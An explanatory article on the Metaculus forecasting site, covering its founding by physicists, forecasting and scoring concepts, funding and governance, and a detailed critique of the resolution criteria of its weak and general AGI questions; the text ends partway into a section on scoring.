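# Metaculus: a forecasting site founded by physicists, and its dates for artificial general intelligence

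## Why two physicists built a forecasting site

Metaculus is a website where volunteers assign probabilities to future events and earn points for accuracy once the outcomes are known. Two physicists at the University of California, Santa Cruz, Anthony Aguirre and Greg Laughlin, started it in 2015 with the data scientist Max Wainwright. Its questions cover elections, epidemics, wars and spaceflight. People outside forecasting know the site mainly for the dates its users give for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work.

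An "AI timeline" is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. A careful one spreads probability over many years, for example a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2035 and 90% by 2060. The stated level matters as much as the years. Two people who agree about everything the technology will do may still give dates for AGI ten years apart if one uses the term once a system can do half of all office jobs and the other waits until it can do 99% of them.

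### From a slider to a headline number

In autumn 2026, Metaculus' home page, *Forecasting for a complex world*, displayed cards, each with a question and the crowd's current answer. On one card, 118 forecasters put the chance that President Trump would sign a federal voter ID bill before January 20, 2029 at 15%. On another, 112 forecasters gave a 43.5% chance that the US would carry out exactly 41 executions in 2026. Only 14 people had forecast when the AI company Anthropic would list on the stock market, and their estimate was November 21, 2026. With groups this small, it is worth checking the number of forecasters before quoting an estimate.

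Signing up is free. On a yes-or-no question, the user moves a slider to a percentage and can read background material and argue in the comments, much as Science News' *Website tests predictive powers of the hive mind* described in 2016. On a question about a date or a quantity, the user assigns probabilities across the range of possible answers. The site combines the forecasts into its headline number, the Community Prediction, which Metaculus describes as a "time-weighted median", meaning a middle value in which recent forecasts count for more. Once the answer is known, staff settle the question and users, who stake their reputation rather than money, gain or lose points.

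The median is the value with half the forecasts below it and half above. Suppose five people expect some invention to arrive in 2028, 2030, 2033, 2040 and 2075. The median is 2033 and the average is 2041. If the last person changes 2075 to 2200, the average rises to 2066 but the median doesn't change, which is the main reason to use it. The median doesn't show how unsure people are, so it helps to also give the middle half, the range between the 25% and 75% points. A forecast with a 25% chance by 2030, 50% by 2033 and 75% by 2040 has a middle half of 2030 to 2040. There is a one in four chance that the event comes sooner, and a one in four chance that it comes later or never.

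A single probability forecast is hard to call right or wrong. If Trump signs the voter ID bill, the people who gave it a 15% chance had still allowed for it. But one can check a long run of forecasts. Of all the events to which a forecaster gave a 15% chance, about 15 in 100 should have happened. This match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies is called calibration.

Good calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. If it rains on one day in ten, a forecaster who announces a 10% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. Good forecasts are also close to 0% or 100% when the facts allow it, a quality that Aguirre (2016) called resolution in *Predicting the Future (of Life)*. (On Metaculus, the word usually means the settling of a question.) A 50% forecast that a fair coin will land heads has excellent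 calibration but very low resolution. People who felt certain of winning a $1.5 billion lottery had high resolution but very poor calibration.

The Brier score combines both qualities in one number. It is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, so a forecaster whose 80% forecasts come true 80% of the time averages 0.16 on them. Answering 50% to every question scores 0.25 whatever happens.

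### What already existed in 2015

Other people had been trying to get forecasts out of crowds for decades. The economist Robin Hanson had argued since around 1990 for "idea futures", markets in which people would bet on disputed claims in science and technology. In a prediction market, as this sort of market is called, people trade contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise. A price of 32 cents means the traders together give the event roughly a 32% chance.

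Hanson later designed a single market in many linked questions. SciCast, a science and technology forecasting site that George Mason University opened in January 2014, drew on those designs. IARPA, a research arm of the US intelligence agencies, funded it. SciCast shut down in June 2015 when its main funding ended. Metaculus opened five months later and covered a similar range of subjects.

IARPA had also paid for a tournament in which five university teams forecast some 500 questions, such as whether a given leader would stay in power. The Good Judgment Project at the University of Pennsylvania, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won. Its researchers described in Scientific American how they ran dozens of experiments over four years on how best to get accurate political forecasts from a crowd. The team called its top 2% of forecasters superforecasters. By the project's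 own account, their pooled forecasts beat the intelligence community's by about 30%.

Metaculus adopted the Good Judgment Project's method, in which people state their probabilities directly, rather than that of a market, in which they have to find a trading partner. Psychologists led the Good Judgment Project, and an economist's ideas shaped SciCast. Metaculus seems to be the only forecasting platform of comparable size founded by physicists.

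### The founders and their reasons

Aguirre is a cosmologist who has worked on the early universe, gravity and the foundations of quantum mechanics. Laughlin is an astrophysicist who studies planets around other stars and has written about the very distant future of the universe. He also wrote a 2014 paper on high-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell securities within fractions of a second. He showed that a trader who wins only 51% of the time is almost certain to profit over enough trades. Wainwright had been a postdoctoral researcher with both of them.

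The site dates from November 2015, according to the EA Forum's wiki entry *Metaculus*. Some of its first visitors were probably variable star observers. On December 30, PAH (2015), in *Scientific prediction markets*, told their forum about "a new citizen science project" of Laughlin's. It had questions on undiscovered planets in the solar system and on KIC 8462852, a star that puzzled astronomers.

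Aguirre's motive came more from the Future of Life Institute (FLI) than from astronomy. He had helped found the nonprofit in 2014 to steer powerful technologies towards benefit and away from catastrophe. In February 2016 he told the physicist Bee (2016), in an email interview for the blog Backreaction, that FLI needed to know how AI, genetic engineering and nanotechnology were likely to develop. FLI could have hired researchers to work that out, but Aguirre wanted to try collecting and combining predictions from many people, hoping that enough participation would make them accurate.

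His second reason was the funding of science. In 2006, Aguirre and the physicist Max Tegmark had started the Foundational Questions Institute, partly to support risky research that national agencies tend to pass over, and somebody had to judge how risky each proposal was. In Aguirre's own field, for example, some theories of the early universe imply that our universe might bear traces of a collision with another one. He thought searching for them was worth a few years of a graduate student's time, but said "no way" to a dedicated satellite without other evidence. A crowd with a track record might help make such judgments, and might even tell a scientist which of 40 unread papers to open first.

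Aguirre repeated the FLI half of the story in an interview with Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, released in February 2025. He said that to steer the future, people have to know a little about what might happen and what would follow from different actions. They also have to find out who is good at predicting. Founders tend to tidy up their origin stories, but this version matches what Aguirre wrote within months of the launch, which is some evidence that it is accurate.

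The January 2016 essay, which has the fullest argument, begins with a frustrating exchange that Aguirre imagined. A worried scientist asks an expert how likely it is that runaway warming will turn Earth into Venus. The expert says it isn't very likely, and repeats this when asked whether that means 0.0001%, 1% or 10%. The answer is useless for deciding how much to spend on the danger, because nobody can compare it with the risk of nuclear war, an engineered virus or a hostile AI. Aguirre said in a 2016 interview with Ronson, in *The Crowd Sees Tomorrow Coming*, that if AI is a tenth as likely as climate change to cause a catastrophe, it should get about a tenth of the money.

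Aguirre proposed estimating the probability of an unlikely event by breaking it into steps. For a war between NATO and Russia, one could ask whether ethnic Russians in Estonia will stage large protests within five years; if they do, whether ten or more protesters will die and whether NATO will send more troops; and if all that happens, whether fighting will break out. Suppose, with invented figures, that the probability is 20% for the protests, 30% for the deaths given protests, 50% for the troops given both, and 10% for fighting given everything before it. The probability of the whole sequence is then 0.3%. Each step is easier to think about than "nuclear war", and some will be resolved soon enough to show whose forecasts were right. But errors multiply too. If each of the four figures is too low by a factor of 1.5, the product is too low by a factor of about five, and it covers only one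 of many ways a war could start. Aguirre granted that any such map of the future would have large blank areas, but thought it much better than having none.

Drawing the map would take many people, a way to find the good predictors among them, and a system to combine and correct their predictions. To find the good predictors, Aguirre drew on the Good Judgment Project, whose data had convinced him that forecasting is a skill people can learn and keep. He didn't think subject knowledge could replace that skill, and used himself as the example in the podcast *The Art of Predicting with Anthony Aguirre and Andrew Critch* (Conn, 2017). He knows a lot about black holes, but if asked how many citations a paper on them will collect, he would expect to lose to someone who knows no physics but has tracked how citations usually grow.

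Aguirre told Bee that he hoped for something like a Wikipedia of predictions, and for a public debate in which people earned the right to speak about the future by having made accurate predictions before. He also stressed writing clear questions, and has since come to value that work more than most of the resulting percentages.

### What Aguirre traced to physics

Aguirre drew fairly modest links between physics and the founding of the site, and most of them concern laboratory habits.

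Experimenters attach an error bar, or margin of uncertainty, to a measurement. Aguirre told Conn of a well-known saying in experimental science that a number without an error bar is meaningless, and he held ordinary predictions to the same standard. He insisted on probabilities because "I think it's going to rain tomorrow" could mean 51% to one listener and 90% to another.

Aguirre explained the need for a crowd in the same terms. An experiment has noise, which shrinks as data accumulate, and systematic error, which biases every reading in the same direction and doesn't shrink with more data. Forecasters have both, he told Ronson. Their individual quirks cancel in a large group, but a shared bias remains. The site can detect and correct that bias using thousands of settled forecasts, while one person's record is usually too short for this.

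A third comparison is with science as an institution. In August 2017 the blogger Scott Alexander (2017) asked in *Why Not More Excitement About Prediction Aggregation?* why sites like Metaculus had not caught on, and Aguirre replied in the comments. He wrote that forecasters need to compete to avoid groupthink, but that pure competition gives them a reason to hoard what they know. He thought the scientific establishment often balanced competition and sharing well, and he wanted Metaculus to do the same, but he admitted that the site's incentives at the time worked against sharing. He had also told Alexander that, with enough settled questions, the site's probabilities would be grounded in an "ensemble". The term is also used in statistical physics, though he didn't make that connection explicit.

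Two other parallels have less support. In the 2017 podcast, Aguirre used statistical mechanics, the physics of large numbers of particles, to explain why some things are easier to forecast than others, not why crowds forecast well. Nobody can track a single air molecule, he said, yet anyone can predict that air released in a corner will fill the room. In these interviews, Aguirre never linked Metaculus to Laughlin's 51% trader, who profits from a tiny edge repeated many times, although the trader's approach sounds like a precursor to the site.

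### The first year's record

On the early site, every question had a yes-or-no answer, users could give probabilities from 1% to 99%, and the crowd's forecast was the plain median. Aguirre's list of topics for Bee included self-driving cars, nuclear fusion, a ninth planet, gravitational waves and computers that play the board game Go.

In 2016, Science News counted about 1,300 registered users and reported a first check on more than 2,000 of their predictions. When users gave an event an 80% chance, it happened about eight times in ten. That was encouraging, but the sample was small. If the predictions were spread evenly over ten levels of confidence, each level held about 200, and chance alone could move the hit rate at 80% by five or six points either way. Users also answered questions from one shared list, so many of their predictions must have concerned the same events, which made the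 number of separate outcomes even smaller.

Aguirre told Ronson that only 85% to 90% of the things users called 99% certain happened. Those users were wrong 10 to 15 times in 100, when a 99% forecast should be wrong only once. But he found that events users put at 1% or 5% happened about that often. This was good news for a site whose founder cared most about unlikely disasters, although 1% is still far higher than the 0.01% a year that he mentioned as one possible figure for nuclear war.

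Metaculus users gave a 32% chance that the United Kingdom would vote to leave the European Union, and it did. The Brier score for that forecast is 0.46, nearly twice as bad as the score for a coin toss. Aguirre replied that the aim is to get the probability, not a yes or a no. He was right that one miss proves little, since events given a 32% chance should happen about a third of the time. But the same defence would excuse nearly any single failure, so the site has to be judged on its long record.

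### Growth, money and control

Metaculus had few resources in its first years. Aguirre told Alexander in 2017 that everyone involved was short of time and that the budget was a "shoestring", perhaps a fiftieth of the IARPA money Tetlock had spent.

Most of the later grants came from Open Philanthropy, a large American funder that took the name Coefficient Giving in 2025. It first supported the site in July 2019. In May 2022 it recommended $5.5 million, hoping for better tools to plan against extreme risks from AI and synthetic pathogens. It gave another $3 million in April 2023 and $2.75 million in April 2024 (Open Philanthropy, 2024; Good Ventures, *Metaculus — Platform Development (2024)*, 2024). It also put $532,400 into tournaments that pit language models against people. These four sums total about $11.8 million.

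The other known grants are much smaller. Effective Altruism Funds, a charity that pools donations, gave about $300,000 in 2021. The FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange, gave $20,000 in October 2022, three weeks before the exchange went bankrupt. Metaculus also sells services, such as custom tournaments and access to its professional forecasters.

In September 2022 the company became a public benefit corporation, a business whose charter commits it to a stated public purpose. Metaculus (2022) said it would foster the forecasting community, help organisations that serve the public good make decisions, widen public access to forecasts, and report on this work every year. It also announced that it had reached one million predictions, on more than 6,000 questions. In its eleventh year Metaculus counted 3,009,077 predictions on 21,138 questions, of which 9,201 had resolved.

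Gaia Dempsey signed the 2022 announcement as chief executive. According to Metaculus, she had been an adviser and then the driving force behind the site's pandemic forecasting. One of the founders stayed on as board president. Deger Turan succeeded Dempsey in 2024. He came from the AI Objectives Institute, where he had developed software to help under-resourced communities communicate with the officials who serve them, according to FAS's *Vehbi Deger Turan*.

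Laughlin has since moved to Yale. Aguirre kept his professorship at Santa Cruz, but by the time of his interview with Filan he was working almost full-time as executive director of FLI, with Metaculus as one of his other roles. FLI had published an open letter in 2023 calling for a pause in advanced AI development, and he still wanted a pause. A founder of the site with the best-known AGI dates therefore also leads a campaign to stop anyone from building AGI for now, and the site's largest known funder gives money to reduce the risks from AI. Neither can set the date, because the Community Prediction is a median of users' forecasts and anyone can join. The people who run and fund Metaculus have more say over which subjects get attention. In 2022 the company named AI as one of four focus areas, along with biosecurity, nuclear security and climate change, and began hiring a team for AI forecasting.

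A newcomer in late 2026 could start with the Metaculus Cup, a season of weekly topical questions with $5,000 in prizes. For the autumn round, Metaculus (2026) promised another $2,500 if the Community Prediction beat a guest forecaster, Kiko Llaneras, a journalist at the Spanish newspaper El País. In 2017 Aguirre had recommended the site to Conn's listeners because, he said, people were still "the best prediction machines, by far". *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that AI programs held five of the top ten places in the summer cup in August; de Neufville works with a company that makes one of those programs. By November, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), AI forecasters equalled or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions.

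## How a question is written and settled, and what the two AGI questions require

Any logged-in user can propose a question on Metaculus, although staff write many of them. According to Metaculus' *FAQ*, readers should be able to agree, before and after the event, whether an outcome meets the question's terms. "When will the United States collapse?" is unsuitable because people could argue for years about what counts as a collapse. An acceptable alternative is a question about the country's score in the Freedom in the World report for 2050, since the answer will be a published number. The rules also exclude questions about private lives, the deaths of particular people, and anything a forecaster might break the law to bring about.

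Moderators choose the best proposals and edit them freely. An accepted question is first listed as "upcoming", when people can still suggest changes to its wording, and then opens for forecasting. At first the site hides the Community Prediction so that early forecasts don't sway later ones. Once a question is open, only administrators can edit it. They try not to change the resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding the outcome, because people have already forecast under them. Forecasting stops on the close date. If the event happens sooner, administrators can move the close to an earlier time, when the outcome was still uncertain, so that nobody earns points for forecasts made after the outcome was known.

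Both AGI questions are about dates. The site also has number, yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. In a multiple-choice question, exactly one option will come true, so the probabilities add up to 100%. One example is "Which AI world will come to pass before 2050?", whose options are different ways that advanced AI might first arrive.

A conditional pair links two existing yes-or-no questions, such as "Will it rain today?" and "Will it rain tomorrow?" Forecasters estimate the chance of rain tomorrow if it rains today, and separately if it doesn't. If it rains today, Metaculus discards the "if it doesn't" forecasts without scoring them and scores the others against tomorrow's weather. Conditional pairs are the closest feature on the site to the chains of conditional steps that Aguirre proposed in 2016 for estimating the risk of nuclear war.

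### How a question ends

Only administrators can resolve a question, and they do so based on its criteria. The background text on the page rarely matters. Metaculus compares the criteria to a legal contract and says that two people who read them carefully should agree on what they are forecasting.

Sometimes a question can't be settled this way, and administrators then have two ways to end it without scoring anyone. They resolve it as "ambiguous" when nobody can establish what happened. One such question was whether at least 100 Russian troops would enter Kyiv in 2022. Some clearly did, but nobody had good evidence of how many. Administrators "annul" a question when it is unclear even though the facts are known.

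"When will a fusion reactor reach ignition?" is one of the site's own examples of annulment. Ignition roughly means getting more energy out of a fusion reaction than went in, but the question had no precise definition. Researchers define the word differently for different fusion methods, and the answer also depends on where one starts counting. Suppose a laser delivers 2 units of energy to a fuel pellet, the pellet releases 3, and the laser drew 300 from the grid. That is a gain of 50% on one way of counting and a loss of 99% on the other. Two forecasters could have read the question with equal care and been forecasting different events. (Formally, the question resolved as ambiguous, because annulment only became an option in April 2023.)

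Administrators also annul a yes-or-no question that has a clear way to end in "yes" but no practical way to end in "no", even if the event happens. Otherwise experienced users would learn that such questions only end in "yes" and would raise their forecasts.

Metaculus can appoint a Resolution Council for questions that might be among the most important 1% on the site. The council is a person or group, named in the criteria, whose judgment settles the question. If a member isn't available when the question has to be settled, Metaculus may choose a replacement.

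### The weak AGI question

Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) opened on January 18, 2020. Its web address still contains the words "first artificial general intelligence system" from an earlier title, which described the question less accurately. Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces the full criteria, which require a single system to do four tasks.

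| Clause | Requirement | Met by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Reliably pass a Turing test good enough for the Loebner Silver Prize | In short tests with ordinary judges; not shown with well-informed ones |
| Pronouns | 90% or more on a robust Winograd schema test, such as Winogrande | Almost certainly |
| Mathematics | 75th percentile on the full mathematics section of an SAT from about 2015–2020, from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | Score yes; limit on training data unproven |
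| Video game | Learn Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and explore all 24 rooms, with under 100 hours of play | Still outstanding in February 2026 |
| Unity | A single system for all four, able for example to explain its SAT answers or describe its progress in the game | Not shown |

The author described these tasks as easy for a typical college-educated person. That overstates how easy they are, since three-quarters of the students who take the SAT score below the required 75th percentile, and most graduates have probably never played Montezuma's Revenge.

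In February 2026, Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school who writes about AI, counted three of the four tasks as done, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), which relayed his post. He credited OpenAI's GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, its GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and its GPT-4 with the SAT, which left only the game. His tally is too generous in several places.

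In a Turing test, judges talk to a person and a machine and try to tell which is which. The Loebner Prize, a yearly contest for chatbots, offered a silver medal for a program that could pass as human in a text conversation, but no program ever won it. The claim that GPT-4.5 can pass as human rests on a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen at the University of California, San Diego, in which judges chatted for five minutes with a person and a machine side by side. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to play a particular character, the judges picked it, rather than the person, as the human 73% of the time.

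The judges were students and paid online participants, though, and Metaculus administrators have set a stricter standard. They take the clause to mean an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges, because Loebner judges used to give the chatbots Winograd schemas. Aguirre (2025) similarly wrote in *Keep the Future Human* that typical people can no longer spot the AI in brief chats, but that a highly adversarial test, in which experts compare the AI with a human expert, can probe almost any human ability. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) ranked this clause as the hardest of the four because it is the only adversarial one. Unlike a fixed exam, a judge can look for mistakes that chatbots are said to make.

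A Winograd schema is a sentence with a pronoun that takes some common sense to interpret. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" is the trophy. If "big" is replaced with "small", "it" is the suitcase. Crediting GPT-3 with meeting this requirement is a mistake, because OpenAI reported in 2020 that it scored just under 90% on the original schemas and about 78% on Winogrande, the larger and harder set named in the criteria. The mistake hardly affects the verdict for 2026, because current models handle far subtler language.

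GPT-4 scored well above the SAT threshold. OpenAI reported a score of 700 out of 800 in mathematics in 2023, and the 75th percentile in 2016 was 600. But the question also limits training data, so that the system has to work out the answers instead of remembering them. Old SAT papers are widely available online, and OpenAI hasn't published what GPT-4 was trained on. To show that a system met the limit, its developer would have to filter out the papers deliberately and say so. If this were the only requirement left unconfirmed, the site's ordinary rules would suggest resolving the question as "ambiguous", unless somebody were willing to make a ruling.

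Montezuma's Revenge is a 1984 game about collecting keys and treasure in an underground maze. It became a well-known problem in AI research because the rewards are so rare that a program learning by trial and error gets almost no feedback. Specialised programs had explored all 24 rooms by the end of 2018, but they needed far more than 100 hours of play. A modern language model has a different advantage because it has probably been trained on walkthroughs of the game. This may be allowed, since the criteria limit SAT papers but not walkthroughs.

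Mollick's tally is weakest on the unity clause, because it relies on a different model for each of three tasks. Results from different systems don't satisfy the criteria, though a newer model can probably do all three. On Manifold, a site where people bet with play money, one trader in the market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* gave the game and the unity clause as the reasons for betting "no". Models have improved so quickly that the main remaining obstacle may be that nobody has bothered to run one system through all four tasks and write up the results.

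### Who settles a dispute

A developer can settle the weak question with a demonstration or by stating confidently and credibly that its system meets the criteria. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts "chosen in good faith by him" decide by majority vote.

The page gives only the author's username, Anthony. This is almost certainly Anthony Aguirre, who co-founded the site to study this subject.

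So in a dispute, Aguirre has one of the three votes and picks the people who have the other two. He needs to persuade one of them to get his way. An official announcement that weak AGI had arrived would also be good publicity for his campaign to pause AGI development. This is a poor arrangement for such a widely quoted question, even if Aguirre would be scrupulous.

There is some evidence that he would be. In *Keep the Future Human*, from March 2025, Aguirre listed OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 as examples of "AGI [weak]", by which he meant general-purpose AI that performs at about the average human level. Elsewhere in the essay he cited the two Metaculus questions as evidence that AGI "by some definition" was probably two to five years off. He used the term in two senses. So he already thought weak AGI existed in his own sense, but he didn't push to close the question, which was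 still open in late October 2025.

Administrators have to enter the result, which is a further check, but a weak one because a founder has been president of the company's board. A Resolution Council of independent people, named in advance, would be a better check. It would also help because the weak AGI question closes on January 1, 2200, and someone other than its author may have to cast that vote.

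The question resolves to the date when someone first publicly described the system and its capabilities, not the date of the vote. A committee voting in 2027 could decide that weak AGI arrived in 2025, so a forecaster in late 2026 should put some probability on dates that have already passed.

### The general AI question

*When will the first general AI system be devised* (Barnett, 2020) sets a harder version of the task. Matthew Barnett is an AI forecaster who later co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work. His question opened on August 23, 2020. Again, a single unified system has to do all the tasks, but they only have to be possible for "at least some humans".

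The question first requires a Turing test that lasts two hours. Participants can exchange text, images and audio files, and judges are told to ask difficult questions that favour the humans. A single success is enough, provided Metaculus administrators think the test was well designed. This is much harder than a five-minute chat, because a judge has time to teach the other party a new card game, come back to a remark from the first ten minutes, or send a recording and ask what is odd about it. The closest public indicator is Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), which was still open in autumn 2025. This suggests that no AI system had passed such a test by then, and the requirement still looks unmet.

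The system also has to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent, using suitable robot hardware and instructions written for people. One satisfactory demonstration is enough. This requirement also looks unmet. Aguirre noted in 2025 that most general AI systems existed only on servers. But he didn't expect a fundamental obstacle, and gave an 85% chance that people would get AI to human level in the physical world by combining existing techniques.

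The exam clause uses MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues. The older wording, which survives in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, required an average of 90% and at least 75% in every subject. By March 2026, according to Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, only the average requirement remained. A system that scored 95% overall but 60% in one subject would now pass, though it would have failed under the old rule. Mistakes in MMLU may explain the change. Researchers who rechecked the test in 2024 found errors in more than half of the virology questions they looked at, so a system that knew virology might have missed the 75% floor because the answer key was wrong.

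AI systems have met the exam clause in its present form. Aguirre put recent models at about 90% in March 2025. A separate Metaculus question, *When will AI achieve competency on multi-choice questions across diverse fields* (isinlor, 2020), resolved with a date of June 20, 2025. That question has its own criteria, so its resolution supports the claim but doesn't prove it.

The coding clause uses APPS, another test by Hendrycks and colleagues. The system has to solve at least 90% of the "interview-level" problems, the middle of three difficulty levels. Only its first answer to each problem counts, and the program has to pass every check. Models in late 2026 write much harder software than this, and Aguirre already described OpenAI's o3 as reportedly reaching top-expert level at coding. Current models can almost certainly meet the requirement, but the clause needs a score on APPS itself. The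 test is no longer popular, so a qualifying result probably hasn't been published.

The general question settles on the earliest of three events: a demonstration, a credible statement by the developer, or a majority vote of Barnett and two experts he picks. Under the older wording, this vote can happen without a dispute, whereas the weak question requires one. The person who wrote one AGI question campaigns against building AGI, and the person who wrote the other runs a company that hopes to automate work. Each can vote on how his own question is settled.

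### Tests that nobody runs

Even if a lab already had a system that could do everything on both lists, neither question would resolve until somebody ran the tests or vouched for the results. Companies have little to gain from that, since customers aren't asking for an AI that can play Montezuma's Revenge. A date on Metaculus might therefore be later than the date when AI can first do what the question requires.

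The Turing test clauses are the most vulnerable to this. A machine can give itself away by performing too well, for example by typing a perfect page in two seconds. A commenter on Manifold's *In what year will we have AGI* thought a fair test would need software that disguised typing speed and people who pretended to be machines, and concluded that "there's no way such a test will actually be performed". Developers also train chatbots to admit that they are AI and to refuse certain requests, so a judge could identify the machine by asking for something forbidden. The refusal would reflect a company's policy, not a limit on the machine's ability.

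Most of these objections have decent answers. A developer can enter a version of its model without those habits, and GPT-4.5 posed as a human when Jones and Bergen told it to. A bet also gives somebody a reason to stage a long test. In 2002, the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a machine would pass a Turing test by 2029, under rules that include two-hour interviews. In autumn 2025, Metaculus users gave an 85% chance that an AI would pass that test before 2030. Robotics companies like to film their robots doing fiddly things with their hands, so a robot capable of building the Ferrari is unlikely to go unfilmed for long, and a "sufficiently similar" demonstration also counts.

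The reply is weaker for the SAT clause. Greater ability doesn't help a system meet a limit on its training data, and the limit gets harder to meet as developers train on more of the internet. A developer's statement or a vote could in principle get around the problem, but either would mean taking someone's word that the system met the limit or quietly ignoring part of the criteria.

### A system that passes without being AGI

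Conversely, a system could meet every requirement and still not be what most people mean by AGI. Neither question requires it to do a job for a month, learn from its mistakes along the way or run a project. Aguirre now describes AGI as a combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence. The weak question, which he apparently wrote in 2020, doesn't test autonomy, and the general question tests it only slightly, through the assembly of the model car.

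Manifold has a market on this, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, whose creator worried that a rigid model, unable to develop new abilities for itself, might still meet the question's criteria. The market stood at 76% for "too weak", but it had only seven traders, and its creator will settle it by personal judgment. It is therefore better evidence that people have this worry than that the worry is justified.

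Defenders of the criteria argue that many narrow programs could meet one of them, but a single system that chats like a person, does school mathematics, plays an unfamiliar game and can talk about all three will probably be able to do much else. This has held up fairly well. The models that passed the language and mathematics clauses did so as a by-product of general training, and they also turned out to be useful for translation, programming and legal drafting. The unity clause rules out a bundle of separate specialised programs, but it doesn't guarantee this breadth, because a developer could still train one large model on exactly these four tasks.

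These two problems push the date in opposite directions. If nobody runs the tests, the Metaculus date comes later than the ability, and if the tests are too easy, it comes earlier than AGI. There is no reason to expect the errors to cancel, and the size of each depends on what the reader means by AGI. Someone who only cares about office work will find the Ferrari clause an irrelevant delay, while someone waiting for a machine that can do any human job will want tests that demand much more than the Ferrari clause does.

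### The case for fixed criteria

Loose definitions also cause problems. Four scholars at UC San Diego (Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks) argue that AGI has already arrived, according to Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California. They reject any single decisive test and rely instead on levels of evidence, as people do when they judge one another's intelligence. The lowest level includes basic literacy and adequate conversation, and the next requires things like gold-medal performance at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. They think leading language models have reached both. Revolutionary scientific discoveries belong to a third, superhuman level, which they don't consider necessary for general intelligence.

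Nobody could have scored a forecast with this approach, though it may well be a more sensible way to think about intelligence than tests involving a toy car and an Atari game. Other experts look at the same models and say that AGI is years away, so the result would depend on whom Metaculus asked. Manifold's "weak AGI" market had this problem because it was to resolve "yes" only if industry experts agreed. One user wanted to bet but rejected that rule, saying that industry experts are biased.

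The value Aguirre places on question-writing also supports fixed criteria. He told Filan that once people have agreed exactly what event they mean, "nobody cares" whether its probability is 70% or 80%, because the difference rarely changes a decision. He made an exception for AGI, saying that a date of 2030 rather than 2035 makes quite a big difference to what people in AI safety work on. If people act on the date, it also matters a great deal whether the Ferrari and the SAT papers are the right things to measure.

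A checkable definition of AGI can still be a poor one. Aguirre mentioned leaked documents in which OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly defined AGI as AI that earns OpenAI $100 billion. An accountant could verify the earnings, but they could result from good marketing rather than general intelligence.

A better argument for fixed criteria is that they let people compare forecasts over time. If the rules stay the same, a change in the date means that forecasters have changed their minds about AI, not about what to call it. Metaculus has only partly kept its questions fixed. The weak question has a new title, and the general question lost its 75% exam floor. Most of the general question's criteria must have been written after it opened in August 2020, because Hendrycks and colleagues published MMLU in September 2020 and APPS in May 2021, and the Ferrari is a "circa-2021" model. Anyone who forecast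 in the first few weeks was working from a different text. This weakens the long-run record, although dropping the exam floor probably made little difference, because the car and the two-hour conversation are now the hardest requirements.

It is also unclear how many forecasters have the criteria in mind. In October 2025, users of Anthony's question could vote on "key factors" that might move the date. The top factors included a war over Taiwan, long chains of reliable steps by AI agents, building permits and an AI enrolling at an arts university in Vienna (presumably a joke). SAT papers and Montezuma's Revenge weren't among them. A war that cut off the supply of chips could affect the date by slowing AI down generally, but the list seems to come from people who were thinking about "AGI" in the ordinary sense.

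### Other definitions on the same site

Later questions on Metaculus use quite different tests. In the long, informed, adversarial Turing test of 2022, all the judges and human participants must be experts on current AI and its failings. The AI passes if at least half of the judges rate it as more human than at least 20% of the people. With ten judges and five people, five of the judges would each have to rate it as more human than one or more of the people. The bar is low in that the AI only has to beat the least convincing human, but the judges know what weaknesses to look for. The question's author proposed it as a clearer definition of AGI than an earlier one on the site. It avoids the Ferrari and the SAT papers, but it relies entirely on somebody organising the test.

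Another question was whether a major AI lab would claim in 2025 to have developed AGI. In October of that year, forecasters put the chance at 1%. It is easy to check whether a lab has made such a claim, but a lab may have commercial or legal reasons to make or avoid one. Metaculus also has a question on how many months will pass between weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI. If that period starts when the weak AGI question resolves, a delay in running the Montezuma's Revenge test would shorten the measured gap by the same amount.

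Barnett has also written a question that involves no test of intelligence. It is about the first year in which world energy consumption will exceed 130% of every earlier year's. Energy use normally grows by a few percent a year at most, so a 30% jump would mean the economy had changed enormously, and AI that could do most human work is a leading candidate for the cause. *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*, by members of the Samotsvety forecasting team, called the question "particularly clean". Statistics agencies would publish the answer regardless of interest in AI, and no developer would have to disclose its training data.

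The same forecasters noted that economic effects will probably lag behind the most advanced systems, which may pose most of the danger. A lab could have a dangerous AI for years before it affected world energy use. The indicator could also miss a transformation that used little extra energy, or rise because of a boom in something else. The question is better than either AGI question for judging when AI will change the economy, but it may resolve too late to serve as a warning.

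## How forecasts are scored and combined

Metaculus is what researchers call a prediction poll, as opposed to a prediction market. It scores each user's probabilities separately and combines them with a formula.

On an early page about scoring, Metaculus explained that it wanted players to state the probability of an outcome rather than bet for or against it. It set four requirements for the scoring. Honest forecasts should earn the most on average. Players as a group should gain only when the crowd is right. A player who correctly defies the crowd should earn far more than one who goes along with it. A single crazy prediction should have little effect on anyone else's score.

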